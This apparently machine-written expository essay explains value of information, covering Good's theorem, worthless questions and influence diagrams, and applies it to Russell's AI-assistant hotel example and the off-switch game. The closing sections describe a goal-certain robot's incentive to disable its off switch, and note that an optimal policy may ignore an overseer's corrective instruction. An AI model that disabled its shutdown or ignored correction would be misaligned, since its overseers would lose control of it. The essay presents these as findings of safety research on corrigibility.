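# When Asking a Question Is Worth Nothing, or Almost Nothing

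## What an answer is worth to someone who has to decide

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning the answer to a question before choosing rather than after. A surgeon deciding whether to order a scan before operating must weigh that improvement against the money, effort and delay of getting the answer, and so must a software assistant deciding whether to check with its owner before spending the owner's money. For some questions the improvement is zero, however interesting the answer, and for many more it is too small to justify the trouble.

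### A hotel for Alice

*Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, illustrates the idea with a story that the philosopher Neth retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or do nothing. Rob's only aim is to do what is best for Alice, but is unsure how much she would like the hotel. If doing nothing counts as 0, the booking might be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, and Rob treats all values in that range as equally likely.

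These numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for the person whose interests count, here Alice. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding a hundred to each wouldn't change any choice. A utility of 8 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other quantities on the same scale. Each value the hotel might have for Alice is a hypothesis. A hypothesis is one way the world, or a person's preferences, might be, and the agent gives each one a probability. Rob's starting probabilities are the prior. The action set is the options he has when he decides, which are booking and doing nothing.

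To compare the two, Rob calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying its utility under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis and adding up the products. Values spread evenly from −40 to 60 average 10, so booking has an expected utility of 10, against 0 for doing nothing. Booking is therefore Rob's best guess, the action with the highest expected utility before any question. But there is a 0.4 probability that booking would leave Alice worse off, by an average of 20 in those cases.

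Now suppose Rob asks Alice first, and she says yes exactly when the hotel's utility is above zero. She says yes with probability 0.6. Rob's revised distribution, called the posterior, is then uniform between 0 and 60, so booking has an expected utility of 30. She says no with probability 0.4, in which case Rob does nothing and gets a utility of 0. Before hearing the answer, Rob can expect 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 from asking, compared with 10 from booking at once, so the question is worth 8.

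The value of 8 comes entirely from the cases where Alice says no. If she says yes, Rob books, as Rob would have done without asking. If she says no, Rob doesn't book, which spares her an average loss of 20. She says no with probability 0.4, so asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.

In Russell's version, Rob defers to Alice by proposing the booking and letting her approval or refusal settle the matter. Someone who only asks hears the answer and then chooses freely. Asking and deferring lead to the same result here because Alice's answer is always true and Rob would follow it anyway. They are no longer equivalent once answers can mislead.

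### The formula

Write P(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, u(a, h) for the utility of action a if h is true, and e for a possible answer. An agent that decides now can expect

V(now) = maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

In words: work out the expected utility of every action and take the largest. An agent that asks first will hear some answer e, replace P(h) by the posterior P(h | e), and only then take the largest. Before the answer arrives, the agent must average over the answers it might hear:

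V(ask) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).

The value of information is the difference:

value of information = V(ask) − V(now).

(Where the hypotheses form a continuous range, as in the hotel example, an average over the range replaces the sum over h.) The two expressions contain the same terms but take the maximum in different places, because an agent that asks chooses an action for each answer, while an agent that does not ask chooses one action for all of them.

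A question gives perfect information if its answer reveals the true hypothesis. The agent can then pick the best action for each hypothesis, so the value of perfect information is Σₕ P(h) maxₐ u(a, h) − V(now). Any other answer gives imperfect information, even if it is true. Suppose Alice will tell Rob only whether the hotel is worth more than 20 to her. With probability 0.4 the answer is yes, the average value is 40, and Rob books. With probability 0.6 it is no, the average is −10, and Rob does nothing. Asking now yields 0.4 × 40 = 16, so the question is worth 6, compared with 8 for perfect information.

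Alice's plain yes or no is worth as much to Rob as perfect information, even though it leaves him very unsure of the hotel's exact value to her. If she told him that value, he would still book exactly when it was above zero, and he would still expect 18. He has only two actions to choose between, so the extra detail can't improve his choice.

The value of perfect information is useful in practice because it sets an upper limit on what any better information could be worth. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section on decision-making by artificial agents, describes an agent that must choose whether to carry an umbrella. Its best policy is worth 77 with the information it has, and would be worth 91 if it could see the actual weather before choosing. No improvement in the forecast can therefore be worth more than 14, and the agent can work this out before it knows anything about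 the improved forecast.

The calculation so far leaves out the utility lost by asking and waiting for the reply. Subtracting that loss gives the net value of asking. If interrupting Alice lowers utility by 3, Rob's question has a net value of 5. If it lowers utility by 9, Rob should book without asking. In a second example from the same textbook section, an agent hears a report that may indicate a fire and can check for smoke before deciding whether to raise the alarm. The check lowers utility by 20 units, brings no reward of its own, and gives only imperfect evidence of fire. Under the best policy, the agent still checks whenever there is a report, because what it sees can change what it does next. The agent could also use a sensor to detect tampering with the alarm. Perfect knowledge of tampering would raise its expected utility by at most 1.7 units, so even a sensor that never errs isn't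 worth using if it lowers utility by 2.

### Free information cannot hurt, in expectation

None of the questions above had a negative value before costs. In general, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditional probability, replacing P(h) with P(h | e) on hearing e. Philosophers usually call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good.

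"Free" here covers more than money. Neth requires that asking change only the agent's probabilities and leave its options and utilities as they were. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check, so he learns that it was dry but can no longer use it when he needs it.

The proof takes a few lines. For each action a and answer e, let

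g(a, e) = Σₕ P(h) P(e | h) u(a, h).

This is the share of a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the answer would be e. Since one answer or another must come, the shares of an action add up to its whole expected utility, and

V(now) = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

By Bayes' rule P(e) P(h | e) equals P(h) P(e | h), so the agent that asks first can expect

V(ask) = Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

Let a* be the best guess. For every answer e, the largest g(a, e) over all actions a is at least g(a*, e), because a* is one of those actions. Summing the largest values over all the answers gives V(ask), and summing g(a*, e) gives V(now), so V(ask) ≥ V(now).

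For Rob and Alice the numbers g(a, e) fit into a small table.

| | Alice would say yes | Alice would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Without asking, Rob must pick a whole row, and the best row gives 10. After asking, Rob can pick the better entry in each column. Asking cannot give Rob less than 10, because an agent that hears an answer can still do whatever it was going to do, which here means picking the same row in both columns.

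The same theorem implies that no single question is worth more than perfect information. After any answer, the agent could ask a second free question that reveals the true hypothesis. The second question cannot lower the agent's expected utility, and its answer makes the first one redundant. Asking both is therefore worth the same as perfect information, so the first question alone cannot be worth more.

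The theorem protects only expected utility. Suppose the hotel is worth 15 to Alice and Rob asks whether it is worth more than 20. She truthfully says no, Rob drops the booking, and she loses the 15 she would have had if he hadn't asked. Under Rob's prior, there is a one in five chance of such a loss, which happens when the value is between 0 and 20. The theorem guarantees only that the gains under the other hypotheses make up for it on average. It also assumes that the agent is sure of its own future good conduct, so an agent that doubts it will update correctly has no such guarantee.

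### Who proved it

The theorem settles an old puzzle about why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer illustrated it in 1957 with an example that *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. Someone is thinking of betting on a horse, Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others about the race. If a probability is simply a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second. John Maynard Keynes had met the same difficulty in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) and admitted that it perplexed him.

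In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out what knowledge is worth to someone who has to decide. He wrote the result on two manuscript pages, which were still unpublished when he died in 1930 and first appeared in print as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Let p be the probability of some unknown proposition, and plot against p the expected utility of the best action available at that p. Ramsey showed that the curve bends upwards everywhere, and the value of knowledge can be read off from the bend.

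Suppose the hotel story has only two hypotheses, and the hotel is worth 30 to Alice with probability p and −20 otherwise. Booking has an expected utility of 50p − 20 and not booking has 0, so her best action is worth 0 until p reaches 0.4 and 50p − 20 after that. If we plot this value as a curve against p, it is at 10 when p = 0.6. A full answer moves p to 1, where the curve is at 30, or to 0, where it is at 0. The straight line between those two points is at 18 when p = 0.6, and the gap of 8 between the line and the curve is the value of the question. Ramsey also considered learning some other fact that only shifts p. If a clue would raise p from 0.6 to 0.8 with probability 0.6 and lower it to 0.3 with probability 0.4, the curve is at 20 and 0 at those points, the average is 12, and the clue is worth 2.

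The argument relies on the curve never bending downwards and on the possible posteriors averaging out to the prior. Skyrms uses this to extend the theorem to cases where the agent learns no definite proposition, as when it thinks a problem through, provided the agent now expects its later probabilities to be trustworthy in this sense.

Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge, published the first version of the argument in *Mind* in 1931. She compares two people who bet many times from the same menu of gambles, one with only a general description of each event and the other with a more specific description as well. Torsell illustrates the comparison with coins from a bag. On average they are fair, but red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3. A bettor who sees the colour can still choose the gamble that the other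 bettor would choose, and departs from it only when another gamble has at least as high an expected return. Over all the bets, the better-informed bettor therefore expects to do at least as well. At even stakes, a bettor who can't see the colour has no bet with a positive expectation, while one who can see it backs heads on red and tails on blue and expects to win 0.48 of the stake per flip. Hosiasson had read Ramsey's work on probability, though apparently not his note on this problem. The Gestapo murdered her in 1942, and philosophers largely overlooked her argument until Torsell compared it with Good's.

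In 1951, the mathematician David Blackwell moved from comparing asking a question with not asking it to comparing two questions. If one source of answers is a copy of another with added noise unrelated to the truth, no decision-maker can expect to do better with the copy than with the original. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage independently proved the theorem on the value of free evidence and gave it a firmer basis. He had shown that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of coherence chooses as if maximizing expected utility, so the value of free evidence follows from having coherent preferences.

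Ronald Howard, an engineer and a founder of decision analysis, expressed the idea as a price in "Information Value Theory" (1966). His example is a construction company preparing a sealed bid for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company is uncertain of both its own costs and the lowest rival bid. Howard calculated its expected profit without further information, then its expected profit if a clairvoyant revealed the lowest rival bid in advance. The difference is the most the company should pay the clairvoyant.

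Good's own three-page paper, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", followed in 1967. In it he answered Ayer directly, arguing that one should prefer the better-informed probability because acting on it has at least as high an expected utility. He also covered evidence a person already has, by treating a look through one's own records as another observation that takes almost no effort. Good made no great claim to originality, but he remarked that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science, Ayer and those who discussed Ayer's paper, had missed the connection with rational choice.

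All these proofs show that the gain is never negative, but its size depends on the case. Ramsey added that the gain must be positive unless the new fact is irrelevant, meaning that it would leave p unchanged. But he assumed an agent who can adjust his action by fine degrees, so that the slightest change in probability calls for a slightly different action. Rob cannot do this, because he must either book a hotel or not. Suppose he asks Alice whether the hotel is worth more than 50 to her. With probability 0.1 she says yes, and the expected utility of booking rises from 10 to 55. With probability 0.9 she says no, and it falls to 5. Rob books either way, so his expected utility is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10, the same as without asking. The answer is relevant, since it changes Rob's probabilities considerably either way, yet the question is worth nothing. Irrelevance is therefore too narrow a test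 for a worthless question, and the theorem alone does not supply the right one.

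## The exact condition for a worthless question

A question is worth zero if and only if every action that was optimal before asking is still optimal after every answer that has positive probability. Rob's question about whether the hotel is worth more than 50 to Alice meets this condition, because booking beats doing nothing whether she says yes or no. This test applies to any decision with finitely many actions and answers, and its proof adds one step to the proof that free information cannot hurt.

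### The proof

As before, g(a, e) is the part of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the answer would be e. Let a* be a best guess. Its parts add up to V(now), while V(ask) adds up the largest part for each answer. Subtracting one from the other gives

value of information = Σₑ [maxₐ g(a, e) − g(a*, e)].

Each answer e has one bracket, which equals P(e) times the amount by which a* falls short of the best available action once the agent has heard e. No bracket is negative, because the maximum is taken over actions that include a*.

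If a* is still optimal after every answer of positive probability, then every shortfall is zero and so is the sum. Conversely, if the question is worth zero, then the sum is zero. Its terms are non-negative, so each must be zero, and a* is still optimal after every answer of positive probability.

An agent with several best guesses needs to check only one of them, and it doesn't matter which. If that guess stays optimal after every answer, the question is worth zero, so all the others stay optimal too. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the same result for decisions with infinitely many actions and answers. Their proof also starts from a quantity that is never negative, and uses the fact that such a quantity can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

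In the formula, Rob's question about the threshold of 20 gets its whole value from the answer "no", which has probability 0.6 and leaves booking with a shortfall of 10, giving 0.6 × 10 = 6. One such answer is enough to give a question value, even if every other answer leaves the best guess unchanged.

### When an answer changes the choice but not the value

De Lara and Gossner quote the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who wrote in 1971 that information has value only if it can affect action. But a question whose answer can affect action may still be worthless, because the agent may switch to an action that is only as good as the one it would have taken anyway.

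Suppose Rob asks whether the hotel is worth more than 40. Alice says yes with probability 0.2, and booking then has an expected utility of 50. She says no with probability 0.8, which leaves the values from −40 to 40, all equally likely. Their average is 0, so booking and doing nothing are then equally good. If Rob decides not to book after a no, the answer has changed his choice. But his expected utility is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 whether or not he books after a no, the same as if he had booked without asking. *The Value of Information and Control* allows for this case by saying that if the value is zero, there is an optimal policy that takes the same action after every answer. Other optimal policies may vary the action.

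By contrast, if two actions are tied before the question, even a weak clue can be worth something. If the hotel's value to Alice were equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, booking and doing nothing would be equally good guesses, and any answer that moved the average away from zero would make one better than the other. A clue that raises the average to 1 or lowers it to −1, with equal probability, would then be worth 0.5 to Rob. Under his actual prior, a clue that moves the average from 10 to 11 or 9 is worth nothing, because he would book either way.

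### When no question can help

A perfectly informative question reveals which hypothesis is true, so it is worthless exactly when one action is optimal under every hypothesis of positive probability. Every other question is then worthless too, since no question is worth more than a perfectly informative one.

The hypotheses can still differ on how much an action is worth. If the hotel might be worth anything from 0 to 100 to Alice, booking is optimal under every hypothesis. The hypotheses can also rank the inferior actions differently. They can have different sets of optimal actions, as long as one action belongs to every set. If a traveller thinks either the bus and the train are tied for best or the bus and the taxi are, she can take the bus without finding out which.

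When no single action is optimal under every hypothesis, perfect information has positive value, but a particular question may still be worthless. In the example of Alice's hotel, whether to book depends on which hypothesis is true, yet Rob's questions about the thresholds of 40 and 50 are still worthless.

### Regions of belief

De Lara and Gossner state the condition geometrically and illustrate it with a small decision problem. There are two hypotheses, and p is the probability of the second. The table shows the utility of three actions.

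| Action | If the first hypothesis is true | If the second is true | Optimal when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1/3 or less |
| B | 2 | 2 | between 1/3 and 4/5 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | 4/5 or more |

An agent's belief here is a point on the line from 0 to 1. The three actions divide this line into regions, one for each action. Asking a question moves the agent's belief from its prior to one of several posteriors. The question is worthless when all the posteriors lie in the region of the best guess, including its edges.

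With a prior of p = 1/2, B is the best guess. A question that would move p to 0.4 or 0.6 is worth nothing, because B would still be the best choice. A question that would move p to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability is worth 0.2, because at 0.2 action A has an expected utility of 2.4 and B only 2, and this gain of 0.4 comes half the time. Perfect information is worth 0.75, because the agent would get 3 or 2.5 with equal probability instead of 2.

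B is the best guess even though it is optimal under neither hypothesis. It is the safe choice, good enough either way, but an agent that knew the truth would always choose something else. Perfect information therefore always has some value when the best guess is a compromise like this.

With three hypotheses, the beliefs fill a triangle whose corners are the cases of certainty, and the region where each action is optimal is a piece of the triangle with straight edges. Each region is convex, meaning that an action that is optimal at two beliefs is also optimal at every belief on the line between them, because every action's expected utility changes at a constant rate along that line. Since the prior is an average of the posteriors, an action that is optimal at every posterior must also be optimal at the prior. To show that a question is worthless, it is therefore enough to find an action that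 is optimal after every answer, without first working out which action is optimal at the prior.

When the agent has two best guesses, its belief sits on the boundary between two regions, and a question is worthless only if every posterior stays in both. In the example, the regions of A and B share only the point p = 1/3, so at that point any question that can move p has positive value. In the triangle, two regions can share a whole edge, and the agent's belief can move along that edge without breaking the tie.

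De Lara and Gossner apply this to someone deciding whether to insure a valuable object and for how much. Below some threshold probability of loss, the best choice is no insurance, and above it the best amount of cover rises smoothly with the probability. Suppose a piece of news is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of loss by a small amount d. Below the threshold, the news is worth nothing because even bad news wouldn't make insurance worth buying. At the threshold, its value is proportional to d. Above the threshold, its value is proportional to d², so halving d cuts the value to a quarter. The news changes the best amount of cover only slightly there, and the old amount is nearly as good as the new one.

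The insured person above the threshold resembles the agent in Ramsey's note, who adjusts his action continuously. Each belief has its own best action, so the region of beliefs for which a given action is best is a single point, and even the slightest relevant news changes the best action.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

A natural alternative is to judge a question by how much uncertainty it removes. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a belief P is −Σₕ P(h) log₂ P(h) and is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely possibilities has six. The information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer lowers the agent's entropy. For a yes-or-no question answered truthfully, the gain equals the entropy of the answer, which reaches its maximum of one bit when yes and no are equally likely.

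The table compares the information gain with the value of information for several questions Rob might ask.

| Is the hotel worth more than | Probability of yes | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0 |

The threshold of 10 gives the most information but isn't the most valuable, and the thresholds of 0 and 20 give the same information but differ in value. The threshold of 40 removes nearly three quarters of a bit of uncertainty and is worthless. A question can also remove very little uncertainty and be worth a lot. If booking is worth 10 to Alice with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, finding out which is true removes only 0.08 bits but saves her 5 on average.

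*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) includes both ways of judging questions. It considers an AI agent with an incomplete request that can either proceed with the task or first use tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, to ask the user or look something up. Under the entropy rule, the agent asks when the information gain exceeds the cost multiplied by a conversion factor. Under the decision-loss rule, it asks when the question lowers the expected loss of its best available decision by more than the cost multiplied by a factor. The decision-loss rule uses the net value of asking, with losses in place of utilities.

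The rules treat worthless questions differently. The decision-loss rule rejects Rob's question about the threshold of 40 if there is any penalty for asking, while the entropy rule accepts it if the penalty is small enough. Dutta and colleagues let the agent use the decision-loss rule when it knows how bad its errors would be, but much of their testing uses Twenty Questions, which suits the entropy rule well because the whole task is to identify a hidden item by narrowing down the candidates.

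Dutta and colleagues prove that the two rules coincide in one case, where the agent announces a probability for each hypothesis and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The agent then does best to announce its own belief, and its expected loss is the entropy of that belief. Each belief has its own best action, as for the person choosing an amount of insurance, so every relevant answer has positive value.

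Chen and Waggoner (2017) show more generally in *Informational Substitutes* that every decision problem has a curve like Ramsey's, and that every curve that never bends downwards belongs to some decision problem. Entropy with its sign reversed is one such curve, so information gain is the value of information for one particular decision problem. Rob's problem has a different curve, made of two straight pieces, so the two problems need not rank questions alike.

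When a question has no information gain, entropy correctly measures its value. The answer leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged, so the question is worthless for every decision.

### Two coins

Someone tosses two fair coins and covers them. An agent can bet that they match, bet that they differ, or pass. A winning bet has a utility of 1, a losing bet has a utility of −1, and passing has a utility of 0. Before the agent sees either coin, all three options have an expected utility of 0, so they are tied for best.

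Suppose the agent looks at the first coin and sees heads. The second coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails, so the coins still match with probability 1/2, and all three options are still optimal. The same is true if the first coin shows tails, or if the agent looks only at the second coin. Seeing either coin alone is therefore worth 0. Seeing both is worth 1, because the agent then knows which bet will win and gains 1 for certain.

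Seeing the first coin rules out two of the four equally likely ways the coins can land, which removes one of the two bits of uncertainty. The agent's belief changes a lot, but it stays on the boundary where the two bets are tied.

Chen and Waggoner call signals of this kind complements, because each is worth more to an agent that has the other. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. The temperature and the dew point are each weak predictors of rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. Signals are substitutes when each is worth less to an agent that has the other. Once the commuter has read the barometer, a look at the clouds is probably worth less. In the extreme case, two signals always agree, and whichever comes second is worthless. Similarly, in the fire-alarm problem in *The Value of Information and Control*, an agent that can see whether anyone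 has tampered with the alarm gains nothing from also seeing the report before it decides whether to check for smoke.

An agent that considers its questions one at a time can miss the value of complementary questions, which are worth more together than separately. Suppose there are two coins, and looking at each one subtracts 0.3 from the agent's reward. Looking at both has a net value of 0.4, but looking at only one has a net value of −0.3. An agent that asks a question only if that question alone has a positive net value will look at neither coin and gain nothing.

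This is consistent with the condition, which concerns a question asked just before the decision. If the agent can look again afterwards, its action set also includes plans, such as looking at the second coin and then betting on a match if it shows heads and on a difference if it shows tails. Ignoring costs, this plan has an expected utility of 0 before either look, 1 if the first coin shows heads, and −1 if it shows tails. Seeing tails on the first coin therefore makes a best guess suboptimal, and looking at that coin is worth 1 when such plans are available.

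Finding useful combinations among many questions is hard in general. Chen and Waggoner consider an agent that can acquire only a limited number of signals. If the signals are substitutes, a fast algorithm can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best selection. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that value without checking exponentially many combinations, even when the signals are independent fair coins.

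It is less clear how often complements matter in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which studies AI-assisted decisions by people, includes the two-coin example but reports no clear case of it in the human-AI tasks it surveys. It values each signal using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the signal's contribution over all the combinations it could join. In the betting example above, each coin would have a Shapley value of 0.5, though it is worth 0 on its own.

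### Adding and removing options

A question can be worthless for one action set and valuable for another, even with the same hypotheses and probabilities. Suppose Rob can also book the hotel for two nights. A second night doubles whatever the hotel is worth to Alice but makes her miss a day's work, which lowers her utility by 45. Two nights have an expected utility of 2 × 10 − 45 = −25, so one night is still the best guess. Before Rob had this option, asking whether the hotel is worth more than 50 was worth nothing. Now, if Alice says yes, one night is worth 55 on average and two nights are worth 65, so Rob gains 10 by booking two. She says yes with probability 0.1, so the question is now worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

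An extra option can also make a question worth less. Suppose that instead of the second night, Rob can arrange for Alice to stay with a friend, which is worth 35 to her for certain. Staying with the friend becomes the best guess. If Rob asks whether the hotel is worth more than 0, even a yes raises the expected utility of booking only to 30. The question was worth 8 before, but it is now worth nothing because no answer would make him book the hotel. Asking whether the hotel is worth more than 50 is worth 2, because a yes makes the hotel better than the friend's house by 20.

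Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, works out when a new option cannot reduce the value of any question, whatever the agent's prior. His example is a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first she can only do nothing or put the hand in a cast. If surgery becomes available, it is the best choice only when she is confident that the bone is displaced. In all those cases she would previously have chosen the cast, so every question is now worth at least as much to her as before.

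Stretching and exercises are better than nothing for a fracture but worse than rest for a sprain, so they become the best choice at intermediate probabilities of a fracture, replacing doing nothing at some probabilities and the cast at others. Before exercises were available, a doctor undecided between doing nothing and the cast benefited from any information that made one look better than the other. With exercises available, a small piece of information is worthless to her, because exercises remain the best choice whatever she hears.

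Whitmeyer proves that this rule holds generally when one option is added to a finite set. If the new option is optimal at some beliefs, and a single existing action was optimal at all of them, no question loses value at any prior. If no single existing action was optimal at all of them, some question loses value at some prior. A two-night booking is optimal only at beliefs where Rob would have booked one night. The friend's house is optimal at all the beliefs where he would have done nothing and at many of those where he would have booked.

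Removing an option can also make questions worthless. If only two actions are ever worth taking and the agent loses one, no information has any value because there is nothing left to decide. Changing the scale of the utilities does not have this effect. Doubling them all doubles the value of every question but leaves the regions unchanged, so a worthless question stays worthless.

### Reading worthlessness from a diagram

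An agent can sometimes tell from an influence diagram that an observation is worthless, without knowing any probabilities or utilities. The diagram has nodes for chance events, decisions and utility. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a direct influence, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent observes before choosing.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, begin with two small diagrams. In the first, the agent sees a coin, calls heads or tails, and gets 1 if the call is right. The coin influences the reward directly, and seeing it is worth 0.5, since a blind guess is right half the time. The second diagram has no arrow from the coin to the reward, so the coin can affect the reward only through the agent's choice. Once the agent has chosen, the coin gives no further information about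 the reward, and some optimal policy ignores it. This holds for any probabilities and utilities assigned to the diagram.

For a single decision, an observation can have positive value only if the decision influences the utility, directly or through other events, and the observation carries information about the utility beyond what the agent's other observations and its choice already provide. One can check the second condition by tracing every path between the observation and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable that the agent already knows blocks any path through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. A variable where they do meet head to head blocks the path unless the agent knows that variable or something it influences. If every path is blocked, a condition called d-separation, the observation is worthless.

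The reversed rule covers cases like a fire alarm that either a fire or tampering can set off. If the agent doesn't know whether the alarm is ringing, learning of tampering doesn't change how likely it thinks a fire is. If it knows the alarm is ringing, learning of tampering makes a fire seem less likely, because tampering could also explain the ringing.

A diagram can prove that an observation is worthless, but not that it is valuable in a particular case. If an observation passes both tests, the theorem shows only that some probabilities and utilities would give it positive value. The proof constructs such a case using random bits that the agent must combine, much as it has to combine the two coins. Rob's question about the threshold of 50 passes both tests but is worthless because of the particular probabilities and utilities. The same is true of looking at the first of the two coins, but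 that result is fragile. If the second coin landed heads with probability 0.9, seeing the first would be worth 0.8.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows that Nilsson and Lauritzen's test from 2000 also works for many problems with several decisions in sequence. The test deletes an arrow into a decision if the arrow can carry no useful information. Deleting one arrow may make another useless, so the test deletes them one at a time until no such arrows remain. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Every remaining arrow from a chance event to a decision carries valuable information for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

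The result applies to "soluble" diagrams, which are roughly those where the agent can choose well at each stage without knowing what policy it followed earlier. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions. The result doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decision. Such a memory can pass the test and still be worthless, because an agent that settles the decision in advance doesn't need to remember it.

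An agent that forgets may have a use for an observation that would be worthless if it remembered everything. Carey and colleagues describe an agent that sees a coin before its first decision but has forgotten the coin by the second, when it sees only its first action. It gets 1 if its second action matches the coin. If it copies the coin in its first action, it can copy that action in its second and get 1 for certain, compared with 0.5 if it couldn't see the first action. Carey and colleagues prove that one condition of a proposed test is necessary for diagrams that allow this kind of forgetting, but whether the test as a whole finds every worthless observation remains open.

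Carey and colleagues also apply this result to AI safety, where the observation may be a corrective instruction from a human overseer. If the instruction can influence the agent's decision only through observations that are worthless to the agent, some optimal policy ignores it.

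## How the value shrinks when the hypotheses nearly agree

A question has some value if one possible answer would show that the best guess is a mistake, but that value may be tiny if the answer is very unlikely. The value depends on the probability that the best guess is wrong and on the average loss when it is.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would want a person to be able to turn it off. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They studied an alternative, a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is.

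In the game, the robot is considering a single action whose utility for the person is U. She knows U but cannot spell out her preferences to the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or press the off switch. Being off has a utility of 0.

| The robot's choice | If she would approve | If she would press the switch |
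|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

Russell's hotel story is this game with particular numbers. Booking is the action, and doing nothing takes the place of being off.

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the person always answers correctly, approving exactly when U is zero or more. Deferring to her is then never worse than the robot's best alternative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than either acting immediately or switching itself off, however confident the robot is that the action is good.

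The proof splits the robot's expectations into two sums. Let B be the expected benefit over the cases where the action is good, which is the probability that U is positive times the average of U in those cases. Let D be the expected damage over the cases where the action is bad, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss. A robot that acts at once gets the benefit and the damage, so it can expect B − D. A robot that switches itself off gets 0. A robot that defers can expect B, because the person lets every good case through and stops every bad one. Hence

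value of information = B − max(B − D, 0) = min(D, B).

If B is larger than D, the robot's best guess is to act, and deferring spares the person the damage D. If D is larger than B, its best guess is to switch off, and deferring gains the benefit B it would have missed. Deferring is therefore worth the smaller of B and D. Neither can be negative, so deferring never does worse, and it is strictly better when both are positive. In Rob's original problem, B is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and D is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so deferring is worth 8, as before.

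The value is zero when either sum is zero, because the same action, acting or switching off, is then optimal under every hypothesis. This is always true for a robot that is certain of U. If the person answers correctly, the robot does equally well whether or not it defers.

The person's answer helps only because it depends on U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, might turn the robot off while it waits, and the robot survives with probability q whatever U is. Waiting then has expected utility q(B − D), which is never more than the larger of B − D and 0, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. A person who sometimes answers wrongly lies somewhere between lightning and the ideal person of Theorem 1.

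*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to a series of decisions in which an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. With only one decision, it reduces to the off-switch game. But the AI asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, not because it is uncertain about what the person wants.

### The chance of being wrong and the cost of being wrong

Now suppose the hypotheses are near-unanimous, so that those holding almost all the probability recommend acting. Suppose also that the exceptions are not bad enough to make switching off the best guess. Then D is smaller than B, and the value of asking is D, or

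value of information = p × L,

where p is the probability that the best guess is wrong and L is the average loss when it is wrong.

The same formula gives the value of perfect information for any number of actions. That value is the best guess's shortfall, averaged over all the hypotheses. The shortfall is zero under hypotheses where the best guess is right. The other hypotheses have a total probability of p and an average shortfall of L, so the value is p × L. This is exact whether or not the hypotheses nearly agree, but when they do, p is usually small. No other question can be worth more than p × L.

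Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, use a simplified model in which halving the air pollution from transport would prevent about 375 strokes a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 800. Suppose a policy that halves this pollution is worth its costs only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. On the current estimate, the best decision is to reject it. If research showed that the true figure was 300, the decision would stay the same and the research would have gained nothing. If it showed 650, the policy would be adopted, and the research would have gained the equivalent of 150 prevented strokes a year.

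In *How to Measure Anything*, Douglas Hubbard names the same two factors, the chance of being wrong and the cost of being wrong. ArtsJournal's *chance cost* summarizes the book for arts managers. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) covers a version of the off-switch game in which the AI and the person each know something the other doesn't. In that version, an AI that sometimes asks can do better than one that always acts, but only in cases where the person would correct it.

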